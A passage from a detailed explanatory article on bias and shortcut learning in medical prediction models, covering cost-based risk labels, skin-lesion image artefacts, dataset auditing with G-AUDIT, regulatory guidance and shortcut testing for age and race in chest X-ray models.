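With cost as Y, the equation roughly held. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, respectively. A developer who checked calibration separately for each group would have found almost nothing wrong.

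The risk score understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. These measurements capture how severe an illness is, which a count of diagnoses doesn't.

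Both results can be true because Black patients cost less at the same level of illness. The difference was $1,801 a year after controlling for the number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 after controlling for the specific illnesses. Black patients also had less spending on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

Patients with insurance may still go without care. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on transport, inflexible jobs, child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care. Their own study doesn't measure how much each cause contributes to the cost gap, but any of them would lower spending without improving health.

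Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the bias. Patients who received little care last year have records with few procedures and low costs, and they tend to cost little the next year as well. Adding race would hardly have helped, since the cost predictions were already about right for both groups.

### Reading the 46.5%

The study's best-known result comes from simulating the programme without the health gap between Black and white patients. The simulation replaced a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

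This result measures the size of the gap and does not forecast what a better algorithm would select. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not available to any algorithm in advance. It also moved patients in only one direction, so white patients who were very ill but had low scores stayed out. When the researchers ranked everyone by predicted illness instead, the Black share was smaller than in the simulation but still far larger than under the cost label.

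Doctors helped decide who enrolled, so they could have corrected for errors in the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Enrolling the same number of patients, but choosing those predicted to have the most chronic illnesses, would have made it 29.2%.

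### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

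| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, but none does badly on the others, so a developer could defend any of them by its accuracy. Yet choosing the illness model over the total-cost model almost doubles the share of Black patients in the selected group. The illness model is also nearly as good at finding the patients the programme can help most. Care management works mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and the patients selected by the illness model accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model.

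The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested replacing the label with an index that combined health and cost, while keeping the inputs and training process the same. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

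The reduction is good evidence that the label had caused most of the measured bias, because the inputs stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that patients would be better off, because a model trained partly on health should do better on a measure of chronic illness, and the experiment didn't follow anyone through the programme.

Brookings calls this gap between the ideal target and the actual one "label choice bias". The manufacturer's choice of cost as the target was common. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

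### How a stroke gets into the record

Like cost, a diagnosis depends on the use of medical care, though it looks like a safer label. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) used logistic regression on records from emergency visits to predict strokes. The strongest predictors included an earlier stroke and cardiovascular disease, as doctors would expect, but also accidental injury, a benign breast lump, colonoscopy and sinusitis.

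An injury can occasionally lead to a stroke, but a benign lump or a screening test is a poor candidate for a cause. What these items share is that the patient went to a doctor, sometimes about a problem that other people would have ignored. A stroke enters the record only after a similar series of events. The patient has to notice the symptoms and seek care, a doctor has to suspect a stroke and order tests, and someone has to record the diagnosis. If false diagnoses are left aside, then

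P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(seeks care) × P(tested) × P(recorded),

where each factor after the first is conditional on the steps before it. A history of sinusitis may raise the second factor without affecting the first. A model trained on recorded strokes estimates only the product. Suppose two patients each have a 2% risk of stroke, but the first one's stroke would reach the record 80% of the time and the second one's 40%. The correct predictions for the label are then 1.6% and 0.8%, and the first patient appears to be at twice the risk.

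The list of predictors doesn't prove that use of care explains each predictor's weight, since people who see doctors often may also be sicker in ways the model's inputs don't capture. Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress that the inputs in health data, like the outcome, are measured imperfectly. For example, sinusitis is recorded only for people who sought care for it.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *ER doctors commonly miss more strokes among women* (2014) reports that doctors overlook the early signs of stroke in tens of thousands of Americans a year, and are more likely to do so in women, members of minorities and people under 45. Younger patients faced nearly seven times the risk of a misdiagnosis. The researchers could identify these errors because the patients had a disabling stroke within a week. If a doctor misses a milder stroke, it might never be recorded.

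### A model that passes every test

In an invented example, two hospitals each have 1,000 patients and 100 places in a programme that helps prevent a serious illness. Some patients have a chronic condition and see a doctor regularly, some have the same condition but get little care, and the rest do not have it.

| | Chronic condition, regular care | Chronic condition, little care | No chronic condition |
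|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at hospital A | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| Patients at hospital B | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Share who fall ill | 30% | 40% | 1% |
| Share with the illness on record | 27% | 10% | 1% |
| Model's prediction | 27% | 10% | 1% |

The researchers train the model at hospital A, where it reaches an AUROC of 0.85 for recorded illness and is perfectly calibrated. When they validate it at hospital B, its AUROC is 0.81 and it is still perfectly calibrated in every group, although the mix of patients is quite different. These results are excellent by the usual standards, but at both hospitals the model gives all 100 places to patients with regular care. Of these patients, 30 would have fallen ill, compared with 40 of the same number of patients with little care.

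External validation at hospital B can't reveal the error because B produces its labels in the same way as hospital A. Validation would reveal it only at a hospital that tested everyone, where 40% of the patients with little care would turn out to be ill instead of the predicted 10%. Searching for an invariant representation would also fail, because the link between the three groups and recorded illness is the same at both hospitals, and a training method that keeps only stable links would keep this one. Under Bellamy and colleagues' definition, the amount of care isn't a shortcut, because its path to the label is conserved.

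Checking the AUROC against true illness wouldn't help much either. At hospital A, the model would score 0.87, while the best possible ranking of the three groups would score 0.89. Most of the pairs in that calculation compare someone who has the chronic condition with someone who doesn't, and the model ranks those correctly. It ranks the two groups that compete for places in the wrong order.

### Choosing a better label

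The Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* advises developers to define what an ideal algorithm would tell the decision-maker before they work with the data. Often, no dataset contains this information. Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that decision-makers usually care about a counterfactual outcome, while the label records the actual one. The doctors in the pneumonia project, for example, wanted to know which patients would die without admission. For a care programme, the ideal target is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it, but each patient's record can show only one of these outcomes.

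Every available label is therefore a substitute, with its own errors.

| Label | What it measures well | What it measures badly |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | care that someone paid for | needs that went untreated |
| Avoidable cost | crises that led to hospital care | crises in people who stayed at home |
| Number of chronic illnesses | the range of a patient's diagnosed problems | undiagnosed illness, and severity |
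| Blood tests and blood pressure | severity | anyone whom nobody measured |
| Death | the final outcome, with few gaps | illness that disables without killing |

The count of chronic illnesses reflects need much better than cost does, but it also depends on access to care, because only diagnosed illnesses are counted. If Black patients' illnesses more often went undiagnosed, the true gap at equal scores was larger than the recorded 4.8 illnesses against 3.8, and a model trained on the count would still rank some of these patients too low. The count also gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure.

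Using death as the outcome avoids most of these recording problems, but a model that predicts death would be of little use for finding who needs help with diabetes. Death also depends on treatment, which is why asthma looked protective. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) presents results from a study of Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. About 5% of its members die in a year, and fewer than 10% of those who died had a predicted risk above 50% at the start of the year.

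For heart attacks, Obermeyer (2023) proposes replacing the doctor's diagnosis with the result of a test for blocked coronary arteries, which he calls a good but imperfect proxy. The result does not depend on the doctor's judgement, but doctors still decide whom to test, and 98% to 99% of patients have no result. The patients doctors choose to test are unlikely to resemble the rest.

He suggests two ways to learn about untested patients. One is to search their later records for signs of a missed heart attack, and the other is to use variation in testing that is as good as random. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used the second approach, because doctors test more patients on some emergency-department shifts than on others. Patients arrive on one shift or another largely by luck, so differences in similar patients' later outcomes can indicate whether the extra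 tests were worthwhile. The results supported their finding that doctors test some patients needlessly and fail to test others who need it.

Where no such natural experiment exists, researchers can still calculate how much unmeasured influences could matter. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend including influences such as access to care in a causal diagram and testing how strongly they could alter the predictions. In the invented hospitals, 10% of the patients with little care have the illness on record. If doctors record 90% of the cases in this group, its true risk is about 11%, and the model correctly ranks it below the patients with regular care, whose risk is 30%. If doctors record less than a third of the cases, the true risk exceeds 30%, and the group with little care should rank higher. Testing a small random sample of these patients could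 show which is the case.

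## Skin-cancer images and auditing the data before training

Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, usually has a more reliable label than medical need does, because a pathologist can examine the removed tissue under a microscope. In skin-cancer models, the spurious signals come mainly from the photographs. Dermatologists take many of these through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens held against the skin. They may lay a ruler beside a worrying mole to record its size, or mark the mole with gentian violet, a purple surgical ink, before cutting it out, and the ruler or ink often shows in the picture. As with the chest drain, these visible signs are there because of a doctor's judgement about the patient, so they become correlated with the disease.

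The camera used can also correlate with the disease. A specialist cancer clinic sees more melanomas than a general clinic because other doctors refer suspicious cases to it, and it often has different equipment. When researchers pool photographs from both, an image's sharpness, colour and format become associated with cancer, even though nobody marked the moles.

### Ink and scale bars

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how ink on the skin affected a network trained on more than 120,000 images and already approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas without ink, marked the skin, and photographed the same lesions again. They also cropped the ink out of the marked images by hand.

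| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. Differences between patients can't explain this, since the lesions were the same. The AUROC fell much less than the specificity because every lesion in the marked set had ink, and raising all the scores by a similar amount hardly changes their order. In a clinic that marks only some lesions, the order would probably get worse too, because an inked benign mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

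The network did better on the cropped images than on the ones that never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also cut away the surrounding skin, which may have contained other misleading signals. The researchers suspect that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, but their experiment measured only the finished network's responses.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with scale bars, the rulers that some dermatoscopes add to the picture. They digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to photographs of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, so nothing else in the image changed. Without a scale bar, another commercial network had a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six scale bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, so at least one made the network classify every benign mole as malignant. Two also lowered the AUROC significantly,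 to 0.520 in the worse case. Both experiments tested products from several years ago, and later versions may react differently.

### Measuring the risk in a dataset

Winkler and colleagues had to suspect ink and scale bars before they could test them. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding possible shortcuts before a model is trained. The method, G-AUDIT, was developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It scores each recorded attribute of the data, such as the patient's age or the type of camera, on utility and detectability. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a network can infer the attribute from the model's input. A shortcut needs both, because a network can't use the camera type if it leaves no trace in the image,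 and using it would do little to improve predictions if it were unrelated to the diagnosis.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute.

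To measure detectability, the researchers train a separate network to predict A from the input X. They use cross-validation, so each image's prediction comes from a network that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the true attribute and its prediction, MI(A; Â). They rescale both measures to adjust for the entropies and for chance agreement.

### One attribute worked through

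Suppose a collection combines 500 large images from a cancer clinic with 500 small ones from a general clinic (the numbers are invented).

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large images, cancer clinic | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Small images, general clinic | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Overall, 20% of the lesions are malignant, which gives the label an entropy of 0.722 bits. Among the large images the share is 30% and the entropy 0.881, while among the small ones the share is 10% and the entropy 0.469. The average of these two entropies is 0.675, so

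MI(A; Y) = 0.722 − 0.675 = 0.047 bits.

A common way to rescale this is to divide it by the mean entropy of the attribute and the label, which here is (1 + 0.722) / 2 = 0.861. The utility is then 0.054, and the correction for chance is negligible with 1,000 images. A model that used only the image size would have a sensitivity of 150/200 and a specificity of 450/800, which gives an AUROC of 0.66, even though a utility of 0.054 is small on a scale that ends at 1.

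Before training, programs usually resize all images to the same dimensions, so a network can infer the original size only from traces such as blur or the look of a particular camera. If it can still classify the original size correctly for 98% of the images in each group, the remaining uncertainty is 0.141 bits and the detectability is 1 − 0.141, or 0.86.

The calculation needs a safeguard, because a network could also predict the size from the disease. Even if the resized images contained no trace of their original size, a network that detects cancer could label every malignant lesion "large" and every benign one "small", and it would be right for 600 of the 1,000 images. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train one network on the malignant images and another on the benign ones, so that detecting cancer doesn't help either network predict size.

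Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, demonstrated the problem with an artefact that did not exist. They left the images unchanged and gave each one an invented attribute that was random but correlated with the diagnosis. When the correlation was strong enough, networks predicted the attribute far better than chance. The apparent detectability vanished when the researchers calculated the conditional mutual information,

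CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y),

which counts only what the prediction reveals about the attribute among images with the same label.

Using separate networks does not remove this leak completely, because G-AUDIT pools their predictions before calculating the ordinary mutual information. In the invented collection, the network for malignant images could learn to predict "large" every time, and the one for benign images "small", because those sizes are more common in their groups. The pooled predictions would then have a detectability of 0.054 even if the images contained no information about size. This hardly matters for an attribute that scores 0.86, but it makes a very low score harder to interpret.

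The safeguard would do harm in data where the input influences the outcome, such as measurements used to predict death. Suppose an injury and a disease can each kill, and the two are independent in the population. Among patients who died, those without the injury are still more likely to have had the disease. Training on the dead and the survivors separately would create this kind of false link, so for such data Drenkow and colleagues use one network for everyone.

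### Image size and year in a public skin collection

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions, after removing images with missing attributes. The label was malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
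| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the two image dimensions had the highest values on both measures, though none of them has a biological connection with cancer. Drenkow and colleagues think the dimensions are proxies for the camera or the clinic. They had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the networks did not receive the original dimensions directly. But fitting a wide picture into a square can distort it, and this distortion might be one of the traces of the original dimensions that the networks used. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour, the attributes that fairness checks usually cover, would have missed the year and both dimensions.

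Since a utility of 0.05 means little to a doctor, the researchers added a test that translates it into a possible loss of AUROC. They insert an obvious artificial mark, such as a watermark, so that its presence matches the label in every training image. They then add or remove the mark in a random share of the images until its utility equals that of the real attribute. They train a model on these images and test it twice, once with the mark distributed as in training and once with the mark on exactly the wrong images.

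For ISIC 2019, the AUROC was about 0.2 lower in the second test, a large loss for a weak association. With equal numbers of malignant and benign images, a watermark with a utility of 0.05 matches the label in only about 63% of images. But the loss is an approximate worst case, because few new clinics would reverse an association completely, and a camera's traces may be harder for a network to use than a watermark. However, the test inserts only one mark, whereas several real signals might act together.

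The earlier experiments by Pavlak and colleagues offer better evidence that the two measures predict harm. They added several kinds of artefact to skin images from HAM10000, a collection from two sites, and varied how strongly the artefacts were associated with cancer. Their statistical test detected the artefact in 32 of 36 combinations. The other four involved very mild image compression, which had practically no effect on the cancer models. Artefacts with higher utility were associated with larger losses of AUROC, and among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses.

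Among the real attributes of HAM10000, the source of the image ranked as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, the presence of a ruler and the presence of ink. Researchers had noticed the rulers and ink by eye, but both ranked below image source, a signal that is spread across the whole picture. Skin colour ranked second in HAM10000 but had no utility in ISIC 2019, so a ranking from one collection can't replace an audit of another.

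### The same audit on text and tables

For text, Drenkow and colleagues used 5,201 passages from medical notes at Johns Hopkins. The task was to recognise stigmatising language, such as "claims" used to cast doubt on what a patient said rather than to refer to insurance. The task isn't disease prediction, but disease-risk models also use notes of this kind. Doctors had labelled the passages for three themes: the patient's credibility, compliance with advice, and appearance or demeanour.

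For the last two themes, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex, so a model could gain more from recognising the vocabulary of surgery or obstetrics than from inferring the patient's demographics. A model that relied on the specialty could still be unfair and make different errors for different groups, because all the obstetric patients in the dataset were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

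The tabular data came from 34,386 patients in intensive care. The task was to predict death from 40 features, including vital signs, laboratory values and treatments. Most of the features came from the first 24 hours. Many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a measurement was missing. A missing temperature, for example, was recorded as a negative number, which any model can detect. The use of a ventilator and of drugs that raise blood pressure was also highly detectable. In the artificial-mark test, marks with the same utilities as the real attributes reduced AUROC by up to 0.2 in the worst case.

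Detectability is less informative here than in images, because a model can directly read any attribute that is already a column in the table. The ranking then depends mostly on utility, which should also be high for a useful predictor. Doctors give these drugs to patients whose circulation is failing, so their use is a real sign of severe illness, but it also records a doctor's decision, like the antibiotic orders in the sepsis model. G-AUDIT cannot measure how much of the association comes from the severity of the illness and how much from the doctor's decision, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to clinical experts.

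### What an audit can miss

G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes. The ISIC 2019 audit had no field for ink or rulers, so it couldn't have found the ink problem directly. Pavlak and colleagues could include ink and rulers for HAM10000 only because other researchers had published the extra annotations. Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would automatically help detect signals such as chest drains, but it would need a column marking which films show a drain, and ChestX-ray14 came without one. An audit can sometimes detect an unrecorded signal through a recorded attribute related to it, as when image size indicates the clinic.

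Examining attributes one at a time can also miss a signal that depends on two of them. Suppose one clinic inks mostly suspicious moles and another inks mostly harmless ones, as reference points. If the two habits cancel out in the pooled data, ink alone has no utility, but a network that recognises the clinic could still use ink to predict cancer.

A high rank doesn't prove that a trained model uses the attribute. In the ISIC experiment, the researchers partly checked this by freezing the representation of a trained cancer model and fitting a new last layer to predict each attribute. The new layer predicted the year and the image height well, with F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.95 when every category was weighted equally. But the photoacoustic example showed that a network can carry such information without relying on it, so confirming a shortcut requires testing the trained model's predictions.

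The audit also takes the label as given, so any bias in who gets diagnosed carries over into the ranking. The scores aren't comparable across datasets, so Drenkow and colleagues set no threshold at which an attribute becomes dangerous.

### Audits among other detection methods

Researchers often call reliance on spurious signals the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people around it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analyses 37 of them in detail. It divides the detection methods into those that examine the model, those that examine the data, and those based on uncertainty and bias. It reports that most current studies of machine learning in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts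 nor mention them.

G-AUDIT is one of the methods that examine the data. The simplest of these calculates the correlation between a suspected signal and the label. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* points out that this may overlook complex relationships and does not establish a cause. Measuring detectability as well shows which of the correlated attributes a model could exploit. Comparing a model's accuracy across subgroups, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with drains, measures real failures but requires subgroup labels and enough patients in each subgroup. Attribution maps don't need these labels, but they show only where in the image the evidence is.

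Only experiments like those with ink and scale bars show that a signal changes the prediction, but these experiments are practical for just a few signals at a time. An audit can help researchers choose which signals to test. It doesn't require a finished cancer model, and researchers can reuse most of it when they add a new label to the same data. They can also audit the test set. If an attribute ranks high there, good test results might depend on a shortcut.

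### What regulators and reviewers ask for

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, uses the skin-cancer problem as an example. It warns of confounding when all diseased cases come from the same instrument or include a ruler, and notes that the resulting errors are hard to find if validation data contain the same pattern. It also warns that a model can learn to recognise image features specific to certain scanners or clinical sites.

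The draft recommends that manufacturers name the sites that supplied the data, give the collection dates, and describe the equipment and the patients. It also recommends that they report results by subgroup and explain how they established the true diagnosis, including how uncertain it is. Test data should generally come from sites that supplied no training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Testing at three sites would probably expose a shortcut based on one clinic's camera, but it could miss a shortcut based on ink if surgeons at all three mark suspicious moles.

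Another recommendation is that manufacturers process test data only in ways that match the finished device and its real use. A specificity of 97.2% measured on images with the ink cropped out by hand would therefore be poor evidence for a product that accepts uncropped photographs.

None of this is binding, and the FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. The final version is on the agency's B-list, for guidance that it will publish as resources allow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is already final. It covers plans that let manufacturers get the agency's agreement to future model changes in advance. Retraining on new images is one such change, and it can introduce a new spurious signal, so an audit of the original data would not be enough.

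TRIPOD+AI lists what a paper on a prediction model should report, and PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge whether a study's methods could have biased its results. *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening*, a review that used PROBAST+AI, describes the tool as covering participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. The review describes checks for information leaking between training and test data, handling of missing values, calibration and external validation. These checks would catch some of the faults in earlier cases, such as a sepsis score that counts predictions made after treatment.

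Both guidelines are for assessing studies of models, but many developers start from a public image collection that someone else assembled. *State of abdominal CT datasets* reports that no established checklist exists for judging whether such a collection is suitable for training, so the researchers built one from PROBAST+AI, TRIPOD+AI and a set of quality criteria for imaging data. They rated each collection's risk as low, moderate or high in seven categories of bias, and entered "not available" where there was too little documentation to judge.

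## Age, sex and race as risk factor or shortcut

A ruler or an ink mark has no influence on whether a mole is cancerous, so a skin-cancer model loses no medical information by ignoring it. Age is harder to judge because many diseases are more common in older people, so a model that infers a patient's age from an image may be right to use it. Sex and skin colour can also be informative, since breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022, *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*). But a model that relies heavily on these traits is likely to miss atypical cases, such as a man with breast cancer or a dark-skinned person with melanoma.

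An invented example shows why proper use of age is hard to tell from a shortcut. Suppose 20% of a clinic's older patients and 4% of its younger ones have fluid around the lungs. A certain shadow is five times as common on the films of people with fluid as on those of people without it, so seeing it multiplies the odds of fluid by five. An older patient with the shadow then has a risk of 56%, and a younger one 17%. Both figures are correct, but if the clinic acts on every risk above 30%, it will treat the older patients with the shadow and send the younger ones home, including those who have fluid. If the clinic sees equal numbers of older and younger patients, a model that can't tell age will give everyone with the shadow a risk of 41%, which is too low for the older patients and too high for the younger ones.

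A model can detect disease better in one age group than in another without using a shortcut. Age is a spurious signal if, for instance, it correlates with the disease in the data only because the healthy volunteers were students.

### Reading a patient's traits from an X-ray

Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can identify patients' self-reported race from several kinds of medical image in which human experts see no sign of it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, had already trained networks to identify a range of patient traits from chest X-rays. They used X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital and from two large public collections, and measured performance by AUROC.

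| Trait | Michigan | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Older (about 60 and over) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | | |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | | |
| Black | 0.66 | | |
| Insured through Medicaid | | 0.70 | |
| Married | | 0.65 | |

The networks may have predicted insurance and marriage from age, without finding any direct sign of either. Age alone predicted Medicaid insurance with an AUROC of 0.70 and marriage with 0.58, so estimating age could account for much of the networks' accuracy. Age may also explain part of the result for race, since it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.61 at Michigan. The networks' AUROC of 0.66 for race is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79) because only 9% of the Michigan patients were Black, so it is weak evidence against Gichoya and colleagues' finding.

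Heatmaps for the sex network highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades. For age they highlighted bones and joints, which suggests that the network used bone density.

### Tying a trait to the diagnosis

Jabbour and colleagues then trained networks to diagnose heart failure in the Michigan patients and pneumonia in the public collections. They chose the training films so that a trait matched the diagnosis perfectly. For example, every patient with heart failure might be a woman and every patient without it a man. The trait and the diagnosis were unrelated in the test films. For comparison, they trained other networks on a similar number of films without this perfect match.

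Tying the diagnosis to sex lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.66 at Michigan, from 0.78 to 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 on CheXpert. Tying it to age lowered the AUROC significantly in the public datasets, but the drop at Michigan could have been chance (p = 0.20). Tying it to the presence of a pacemaker did not measurably lower it, though few patients had one.

A perfect link between heart failure and sex is an extreme test, because it makes their labels identical. The experiment can't show how much harm the weaker links in ordinary hospital data do.

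Changing which patients are in the training set changes more than the link between one trait and the diagnosis. To avoid this, the researchers ran another version with the same films throughout. They blurred each film very slightly and tied the strength of the blur to the diagnosis. The loss was significant for the two pairs of blurs that a network could distinguish most easily (AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.85), but not for the hardest pair (0.73). This fits Hermann and colleagues' account of easily extracted features.

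Jabbour and colleagues also tried to reduce the network's reliance on such shortcuts. They pretrained a network on the public collections, trained it to detect pneumonia in Michigan X-rays without the skew, and froze its representation. They then trained only the last layer on the skewed heart-failure data. With data skewed by age, the AUROC for heart failure rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Some of that gain probably came from the extra X-rays, since pretraining on the public collections and then retraining every layer gave 0.71. The method did not fully remove the shortcut. With data skewed by sex, the network's heart-failure scores still predicted the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.92 for an ordinary network.

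### How shortcut testing works

The photoacoustic devices showed that a network can encode information without using it. Brown and colleagues therefore designed shortcut testing, which varies how much age information a network encodes and measures whether its unfairness changes too. They applied it to networks that detect findings in ChestX-ray14, mainly effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall.

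They give the network a second output, which predicts the patient's age from the same representation that the disease output uses. In its simplest form, each training step changes the weights θ of the shared layers by

Δθ = −η (∂L_disease/∂θ + γ ∂L_age/∂θ),

where η is the step size, L_disease and L_age are the losses of the two outputs, and γ is a number that the researchers choose. The age output's own weights always change so as to predict age better.

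Suppose a small increase in one shared weight would not affect the disease prediction but would improve the age prediction, giving gradients of 0 for disease and −2 for age. With γ = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2η and the representation gains information about age. With γ = 0, the weight doesn't change, as in ordinary training. With γ = −0.1, the weight falls by 0.2η, so the shared layers learn to remove information about age while the age output is still trained to predict it. This last setting is called gradient reversal.

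After training, the researchers discard the age output, freeze the representation and fit a new linear layer to predict age from it. A lower average error means the representation encodes more information about age. Guessing the mean age for everyone gives an average error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age gives 6.4. A network trained only to detect effusion gives 11.9, so it learned some information about age without being trained to.

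To measure unfairness, they fit two logistic curves. One describes how the chance of a correct alarm changes with age among patients with an effusion, and the other how the chance of a false alarm changes among patients without one:

log odds of an alarm = c + b × age.

Their measure, called separation, is the mean absolute value of the two slopes, s = (|b₁| + |b₀|) / 2. A value of 0 means that neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age. A value of 0.01 means that the odds change by about 10.5% per decade of life (a factor of e^0.1).

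Each experiment produced 125 networks, with five random seeds for each of 25 values of γ from −0.1 to 0.1. Brown and colleagues left out networks with an AUROC below 0.8, ranked the rest by age error and by separation, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A smaller age error means stronger encoding of age, so a negative correlation means that networks that encode age more strongly tend to be less fair.

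### Results for effusion and enlarged hearts

To check the test, the researchers also made two altered training sets by leaving out films. In the biased set, patients with an effusion were much older than those without one, while in the balanced set the ages matched. The AUROC and separation below are for ordinary networks without an age output.

| Training set | Mean age with / without effusion | AUROC | Separation | Correlation of age error and separation |
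|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 / 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 55.8 / 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | 50.1 / 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The correlation was strong where the researchers had created a shortcut and absent where they had removed the age difference, as it should be if the test works. The biased networks' higher AUROC was misleading, because their performance fell on test films in which age and effusion were less strongly linked. Gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness of these networks and lowered their AUROC only slightly.

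When networks are trained on different datasets, how much each one encodes age is a poor guide to its fairness. Among networks that encoded age to a similar degree, with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether race acts as a shortcut in a model that detects enlarged hearts on CheXpert chest X-rays. In these data, 19.8% of Black patients and 11.5% of white patients had an enlarged heart. Here they measured encoding by the AUROC for predicting race, so a positive correlation between encoding and unfairness indicates a shortcut. The correlation was 0.47. Some of the networks that encoded race less were fairer than the ordinary network and just as accurate.

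It is less clear whether age is a shortcut in the original effusion data. Reducing the encoding of age made the networks slightly fairer but also less accurate, as would happen in the invented clinic if a model that used age correctly could no longer use it. Brown and colleagues allow for this by defining a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that harms fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. Balanced training gave the same AUROC with almost no unfairness, which suggests that the link with age added little to performance in this case.

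### Reading a flat curve

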